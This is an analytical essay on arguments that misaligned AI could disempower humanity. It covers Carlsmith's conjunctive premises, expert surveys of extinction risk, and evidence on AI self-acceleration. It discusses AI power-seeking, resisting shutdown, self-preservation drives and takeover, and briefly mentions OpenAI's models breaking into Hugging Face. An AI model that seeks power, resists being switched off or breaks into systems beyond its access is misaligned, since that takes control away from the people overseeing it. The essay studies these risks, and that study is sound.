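Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe is conjunctive, meaning it works only if every premise is true. The probability that all the premises are true is at most that of the least likely one, and adding a premise can lower it but not raise it. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several possibilities is enough, so adding another can raise the probability of the conclusion. For example, if ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

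If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, humanity avoids it as long as any one of them goes right. The same argument can therefore be conjunctive about catastrophe and disjunctive about avoiding it.

Soares thinks this structure pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. People who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and if they give each step about 50%, the total is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave him very little chance.

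The premises may have a common cause, and the usual mistake in multiplying their probabilities is to forget this. For example, governments and companies might be equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, each of six premises independently has a 90% chance of being true, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Each premise is then 50% likely on its own. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but the true probability that all six hold is about 27%, nearly all of it from the careless case. A forecaster should give the first premise 50%, the second 82% if the first is true, and each of the rest about 90% if all those before it are true, because each true premise makes carelessness more likely.

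Carlsmith's estimates are conditional in this way, so his method isn't wrong in principle, but it is hard to imagine vividly enough that the earlier premises have come true. Soares suspects, for example, that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, which would make premise 5 very likely if premise 4 were true. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point and said he had been considering a revision.

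But some predictions do require many unlikely things to happen. Carlsmith's example is that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. The right way to assess such a prediction is to break it into parts, because someone who judged it as a whole might not notice how many unlikely events it requires. A vivid story about AI can mislead in a similar way. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true, yet people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go".

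Soares suggests also writing a conjunctive argument for survival. For example, humanity might survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful about it. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not Soares's own estimates, would then give a 22.5% chance of survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid catastrophe when he should ask how they could reach a state in which it was extremely unlikely. Carlsmith replied to Soares that the argument depends on whether survival requires all three conditions, since people might, for instance, solve alignment in fifteen years.

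A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a 5% estimate amounts to 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster by 2070. This is correct, but about half of that confidence comes from the chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by then (35 percentage points) or that there won't be strong incentives to build them (another 13), not from an expectation that they would be safe.

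The number of premises doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. Soares got 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with six. Carlsmith got about 5% with both, but he deliberately kept the two consistent, so his match is weak evidence. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. People who work on alignment have used the same six premises to reach totals from 3% to 69%. Combined with the wide gaps on premises 3 and 5, this range suggests that beliefs about alignment and about how people will respond to failures matter more than the number of premises.

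Carlsmith also regards his total as a lower bound, because AI systems could take power even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build them out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two to allow for this, and Soares would add more.

### Five groups of premises

Other writers divide the argument at slightly different points. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, including one that some systems will develop misaligned goals and another that they will seek power to achieve them. Separating these two claims is useful because a system could have misaligned goals without seeking power. When they are kept separate, the premises of all three versions fall into five groups.

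| Group | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence | By 2070, people can build systems that beat the best humans at some powerful tasks, and have strong incentives to | No premise about timing or incentives; the argument applies if anyone builds superhuman AI |
| Goals and power | Almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways | Systems pursue strange goals persistently and take resources for them |
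| Training | Developers fail to give the system safe goals | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | Training almost certainly fails to produce safe drives |
| Correction | One system's lead is too large for anyone to stop it | People fail to contain failures, which grow until humanity loses power | Superhuman AI wins any conflict with humanity |
| Value and probability | Humanity permanently loses control of its future | Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe; about 5% likely by 2070, later revised to over 10% | Everyone dies, almost certainly, if anyone builds it |

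## What AI researchers, forecasters and AI safety leaders believe

Using the same six premises, Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at about 5% and Soares at about 69%. Both have spent years working on AI risk, so their disagreement is a poor guide to what people outside the alignment community think. Surveys of larger groups give a better idea, although respondents usually give an overall probability of disaster rather than their views on each premise.

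### Researchers who publish on AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in a leading AI conference or journal the year before. About 15% of those contacted replied. Grace and colleagues offered a $50 reward and kept the invitation vague so that people would not decide whether to take part based on strong feelings about AI risk.

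Respondents each answered one of three questions about how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

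The median answer was 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI and 5% when it did not, even though loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. This looks like the conjunction fallacy again, since naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture. People also tend to answer in round numbers, and 5% and 10% are adjacent round numbers, so the real difference may be smaller. In either case, the 5% figure depends partly on the wording. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

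About 68% of these researchers thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would be more likely to turn out well than badly. But nearly half of that group also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Grace and colleagues also asked about some of the premises, including a summary of Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other AI problems. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that, if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five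 years.

Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. So most of these researchers accepted a weak form of the misalignment premise, that AI will do things its developers did not foresee, but they were much less sure that it would seek power.

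In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides the variety of researchers' views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers with recent AI preprints and asked them to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%).

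This result doesn't contradict the median of 5%. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The existential risk category was also narrow, because O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the four categories cover at most 10.4% of answers, since one answer could be counted in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Even on the broader count, these worries were no more common than worries about malicious use alone.

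O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The term usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual work, but the researchers left it undefined. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. People who thought AGI was inevitable were therefore more likely to worry most about losing control of AI, but the great majority of them still worried most about something else.

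### Forecasters, security professionals and safety leaders

Forecasters can assume one premise and estimate what follows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round of a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-run questions. They answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute counted an AI-related event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

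| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario assumes that the capability premise is true, so the 10% reflects the median expert's view of the rest of the arguments. Carlsmith's figures imply a similar number, about 8%, for someone who is certain that people can build the systems he describes. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Carlsmith estimated the probability of disempowerment by 2070, with or without deaths, while the institute's definition also covers people using AI to kill. But the median expert's estimate is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

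In written explanations of their answers, optimists and pessimists among the experts and forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments into protective measures before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. That question concerns correction, the premise on which Carlsmith and Soares also differed widely.

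A weaker claim had much more support. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public only 35%. Superforecasters are not AI specialists, so their agreement is evidence that the weaker premise about AI accidents and attacks has support well outside the alignment community.

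People who work in national security have different training and different reasons to worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security officials and other specialists between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that they included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Most respondents (93%) had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey and was a partner in it.

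In this survey, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050, so the median was below 5%. A third expected that within ten years AI would be operating beyond human control, with no way to regain it. At the launch event, one of the report's authors described the respondents as "very confident" of this, which is wrong if only a third expected it.

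The security professionals most often ranked misuse by adversaries among the top threats. Their answers on control are closer to those of the alignment community. None were highly confident that operators could regain control of a rogue AI in cybersecurity, and nearly half said that it depends entirely on how the system is set up. The survey closed just before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain these doubts.

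AI safety leaders gave a higher probability of extinction or disempowerment than AI researchers had. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed people who planned to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

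Some of these leaders had different outcomes in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Not all of them treated misaligned AI as the main priority. About 73% wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the leaders as a group leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expected AGI later.

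### Why the figures do not form a ranking

It is tempting to line these groups up from least to most worried, but they answered different questions.

| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI researchers | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
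| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| AI experts on a forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | Chance that over 10% of humanity dies in an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| National security professionals | April–July 2026 | Chance that AI causes at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% gave 5% or more |

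If people lived comfortably but permanently lost power to machines, that would count as a disaster in the 2023 survey and the safety leaders' survey, but not in the two surveys that count deaths. Only the security professionals' definition would cover someone using AI to design a pathogen that killed 100 million people. The other survey that counts deaths sets its threshold at a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, or about eighty times the security professionals' threshold.

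Other researchers set the threshold for catastrophe lower still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a financial loss of more than $100 billion as an example of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same amount of damage to define a major harm event, and reserved "catastrophe" for something far worse. The 2026 paper describes a study of 272 experts in late 2025, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. This sounds far more alarming than any result in the table, but the outcomes it counts as catastrophic can be much less severe.

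The researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25% are the best figures to compare, because the two questions were worded similarly. They were asked more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Agreement premise by premise

Field's survey is smaller than most of the others, but it is the most useful here because it asked safety researchers and other experts about the same nine statements. Their answers can show which premises separate the two groups, which overall probabilities can't. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the last column gives the difference between safety researchers and academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists.

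| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.70 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.32 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
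| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that people should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.52 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
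| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.15 |

The two groups are fairly close on whether AI will have goals and drives of its own, although much of the philosophical debate has focused on orthogonality and instrumental convergence. They differ more on capability (whether AGI is near and whether current methods can produce it) and correction (whether people can turn off an AI that misbehaves). Field's statements do not cover the premise about training, so the survey cannot show whether outsiders expect developers to succeed in giving AI the goals they intend.

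The wording of the statements makes some of the gaps hard to interpret. Only a very confident person would agree that people can "always just" turn AIs off, and the academics' average of 2.93 is almost exactly neutral. About 35% of all respondents agreed. Academics are therefore divided on this statement, while safety researchers firmly reject it. The near-agreement on the statement about drives could come partly from the word "spontaneously", because a safety researcher who expects AI to protect itself only as a means to other goals might hesitate to say that such drives emerge that way.

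The number of safety researchers behind these averages is tiny. All nine of their averages are whole numbers of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, for example, and 3.71 is 26/7), so there were almost certainly seven of them. By the same reasoning there were fourteen people from industry. A rough way to estimate how far an average might be off by chance is the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of people)

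Based on the spread of answers in the whole sample, the average for the seven safety researchers is uncertain by between 0.4 and 0.5 of a point, depending on the statement. The gaps of a point or more are at least twice that size, so they are probably not due to chance. The gap on drives could easily be due to chance. If three of the seven had each answered one step lower, the safety researchers would have been less convinced of that statement than the academics.

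The gap in answers about the off switch is much more reliable. An average of 1.29 across seven answers means that at least five people strongly disagreed and nobody agreed. However, such calculations cannot show whether researchers drawn mostly from one fellowship program are typical of the field.

Of all 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve researchers' attention and still be exaggerated by the people who talk about it most.

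### Do skeptics know the literature?

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a controllable tool tended to trust that it could be switched off, to think the risks overstated and to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to seek self-preservation and to want more caution. The first cluster was less familiar with the alignment community's concepts, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

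The data partly support this. Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Only 15% of the experts who knew this concept at least fairly well agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. The pattern for instrumental convergence was similar but weaker. Of the experts who knew that concept well, 29% expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. About 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence this well, which explains the mistaken figure in Field's abstract.

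These relationships are not very strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which means the two share only about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Most of the disagreement among these experts must have come from something else, although a single question about one term is a crude measure of how much someone has read.

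In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Even if this difference arose entirely because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, unfamiliarity would explain only four of the twenty percentage points between AI researchers and safety leaders. However, someone could think a lot about the effects of AI without reading much alignment research, or the reverse.

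(Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That can't be right, because they put the same group's median for that outcome at 5%, which means that at least half of the group gave 5% or less.)

About 55% of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field found some support for this, since the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the other experts were. Each side can therefore point to something the other knows less well, but neither finding shows that learning more would change anyone's mind. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that scientists have often blamed the public's mistrust of new technology on ignorance, an explanation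 that social research has found flawed. Experts could make the same mistake when they try to explain why other experts disagree with them.

### Do believers select themselves?

The rival explanation is that people who find the arguments convincing join the alignment community, while unconvinced people work on something else. Safety researchers would then be more worried than other experts even if nothing they had read since joining had changed their views.

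The AI safety community may both attract people who are worried about AI and make them more worried. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined career that shows how this could happen. A computer science student who cares about ethics joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers forums about the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads the forums' safety research after work. A student who found *Superintelligence* unconvincing would probably have left after reading it, while those who stay keep learning from people who share their conclusions.

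A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), takes up this work's concern about "monoculture", in which a close-knit group with its own jargon relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their evidence in a form that outsiders can check. This would make it easier to tell whether the members' agreement rests on good evidence, though it would not change who joins.

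A safety researcher objected that the organizers of the safety leaders' survey had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, encouraged them to read memos by prominent people with those views, polled them, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The researcher estimated that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The objection was mainly about the result on people using AI to seize power, a concern several of the memos had promoted, but the point about invitations applies equally to the 25% figure.

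One of the organizers accepted that the group was selected in this way, and thought it fair for an event about existential risk. The organizer doubted that the memos had much influence, because attendees' votes soon determined which ones were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them. The organizer also said that the main lesson of the survey was how widely leaders disagree, which the range from 5% to 95% supports. But the choice of invitees could still have raised the average despite this disagreement, so the organizer answered the concern about the memos better than the one about the invitations.

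*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large an effect self-selection can have. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper acknowledges that attendees chose ranges instead of writing in a number, that the wording was slightly different, and that AI had advanced since the 2023 survey. Still, their median was even higher than that of the safety leaders, who had presumably read far more, so being interested enough to attend seems to go with a very high estimate.

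Selection can also push estimates down. People who choose a career building AI probably expect it to do some good, and those who come to fear it may leave or switch to safety research, so the 5% median also comes from a self-selected group. Low response rates add to the selection. Of the researchers contacted, 85% did not reply to Grace and colleagues, and more than 90% did not reply to O'Donovan and colleagues. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that nonresponse had distorted their results and found nothing large.

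### Why the correlations cannot settle it

Both explanations predict that people who know the alignment literature will be more worried than people who don't, so a survey can't distinguish between them. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers hear a short version of the argument and 200 are convinced. Half of those 200 go on to read the literature, but only 5% of the other 800 do, and nobody changes their mind afterward. Then 100 of the 140 readers (71%) are worried, compared with 100 of the 860 who did not read further (12%).

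Now imagine 1,000 researchers, 12% of whom are worried at the start. A university picks 140 of them at random and makes them read the literature, after which 71% of those 140 are worried. A survey would find the same results as in the first case, with 71% of readers worried and 12% of everyone else, even though reading had no effect in that case and greatly increased worry in this one.

A third factor could produce the same pattern. People who like abstract arguments about very advanced systems might be more inclined both to read alignment research and to think of AI as an agent. Field mentions a similar distinction between a philosophical approach, which starts from the limits of what AI could become, and an engineering approach, which starts from existing systems. People with an engineering outlook might read the whole literature and remain unconvinced because they do not think arguments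 about hypothetical systems are good evidence.

Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the same people's beliefs before and after they encounter the arguments, ideally with the readings assigned at random. Field tried a small version of this with short texts, and opinions barely changed. This is evidence that a brief introduction would not close the gap, but five minutes of reading is a weak test of how years of familiarity might affect opinions.

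Even if selection explained the whole gap, the safety researchers could still be right. People who find the evidence for evolution convincing are more likely to become biologists, but that doesn't discredit biology. Biologists' agreement is good evidence because they have tested the theory in many ways that could have proved it wrong. For the premises about AI, evidence from similar tests has to come from the fields that study each premise.

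## The premise that AI will soon surpass human experts and then accelerate

Machine learning and economics have more to say about the capability premise than other fields do. Specialists in both disagree about it, partly because it combines three claims:

- AI will outperform human experts at most intellectual work.
- It will do so within a few decades.
- AI will then sharply speed up its own development.

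Of the three main versions of the misalignment argument, only Bostrom's clearly depends on AI progress accelerating after AI surpasses human experts. A specialist can therefore accept all of Carlsmith's claims about capability and still consider an intelligence explosion far-fetched.

### Surpassing experts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That figure is now out of date. The question was also narrow, since respondents could doubt the methods of the time and still expect new ones to work.

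Developers did change their methods, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives rewards for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After their initial training, they were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. The 76% may have been right about scaling up the older methods, but their answer did not predict well what AI could do by late 2026.

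Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude had found the proof, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Two months earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, but they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. This concession is especially good evidence of outside support because they made it while criticizing the companies.

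Software has changed almost as much. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote a program of about 535,000 lines in another programming language in 11 days.

In both fields a computer can check much of the work, and AI does worse where such checks aren't possible. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65% of the available marks. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). So AI has surpassed experts at some of the hardest intellectual work, but not yet at most intellectual work. Few people who have seen these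 results would still say that only the alignment community believes the broader claim that AI will soon surpass human experts.

### When it will happen

The panel that supplied the risk forecasts for slow and rapid progress has also forecast when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, uses a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

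The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% only in the late 2050s. Carlsmith gave 65% by 2070 for systems that need to excel at far fewer things. Experts with no particular attachment to the alignment community therefore accept something close to Carlsmith's premise about timing.

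| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as defined above, assuming it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |

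Both dates from AI researchers come from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked separately about tasks and occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Anyone who quotes either date should say exactly what the respondents were forecasting.

Forecasters may also be reacting too slowly. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time they take a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours.

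Some people in the alignment community expect a related milestone much sooner. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all six of the group's members predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. This forecast and the panel's 2050 could both be right, because AI could take over AI research long before it could do the work of every lawyer and architect. But that would require automated AI research to take many years to lead to AI that can do everything else, and the AI Futures Project expects that step to be fast.

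### How AI could speed up its own development

A simple equation from the economics of growth makes clear what the claim about acceleration depends on:

g = a × E ÷ A^(1/r)

Here A is the quality of AI software, g is the rate at which A grows, E is research effort, a is a constant and r is the returns to research. Dividing by A^(1/r) accounts for progress becoming harder as the easy discoveries run out. Each time A doubles, keeping g constant takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort, which is twice as much if r is 1 and about 1.4 times as much if r is 2.

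While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once AI does the research, better AI also means more research effort. If E rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

g = a × A^(1 − 1/r)

Progress now speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of A takes one year. Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger.

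| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years |
| 2/3 | 141% | 75 years |

AI does all the research in every row, so an explosion requires high enough returns to research as well as a feedback loop.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful philosophical argument that the process would go far. It has three premises:

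1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers supports the premise about human-level AI partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to match it. The step beyond human level relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Engineers can improve a program and run it on better hardware, whereas people can't have much cleverer children just by reproducing more skillfully. Each system then designs a better one, and under the proportionality thesis the gains don't shrink, which is roughly the assumption that r is at least 1.

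A person could accept all of Chalmers's argument and still expect nothing dramatic from AI this century. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, and says that a disaster or a decision not to build such systems could prevent any of these developments.

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs far stronger evidence than this, and gives several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas become harder to find. A component of research that does not improve may hold back the rest. Chips and power supplies face physical limits. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess, so even explosive growth in hardware might not produce an intelligence explosion.

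The best-documented of these objections is that ideas become harder to find. Thorstad cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the growth equation already accounts for this. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's estimates imply that r is about one-third, which is low enough for self-driven progress to fade.

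Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with acceleration, and Thorstad's objection works only if the returns to AI research are more like the whole economy's than the chip industry's. Nobody has measured those returns well. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range for r from about 0.4 to 3.6, which includes values that imply an explosion and values that imply progress would fade. Physical limits are a weaker objection to the catastrophe argument, because they would eventually stop an explosion, but perhaps only after AI had become far more capable than people.

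Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, developed the objection about bottlenecks in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). In Luuk's simulations, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, like physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. Luuk accepts that purely digital work has much weaker bottlenecks. Since AI research is mostly digital, the simulations cast more doubt on a sudden leap in biotechnology or manufacturing than on a rapid improvement in AI itself.

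### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Until recently, nobody could test this premise, because AI did very little AI research. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The Decoder reported a statement from June that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless "leading" work means much more than deciding its direction, so neither is very informative without an exact definition.

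Staff surveys are not much better. In May, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, criticized Anthropic for relying on a small employee survey to show that its models could not automate research. METR had seen how misleading such surveys can be in its own 2025 experiment, where software developers using the AI tools of the time took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed that AI had made them 20% faster. METR's assessments come from near the alignment community, however, since it grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

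METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, using data on performance, staffing and computing power and about 15 interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The AI Futures Project calculates that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

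The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

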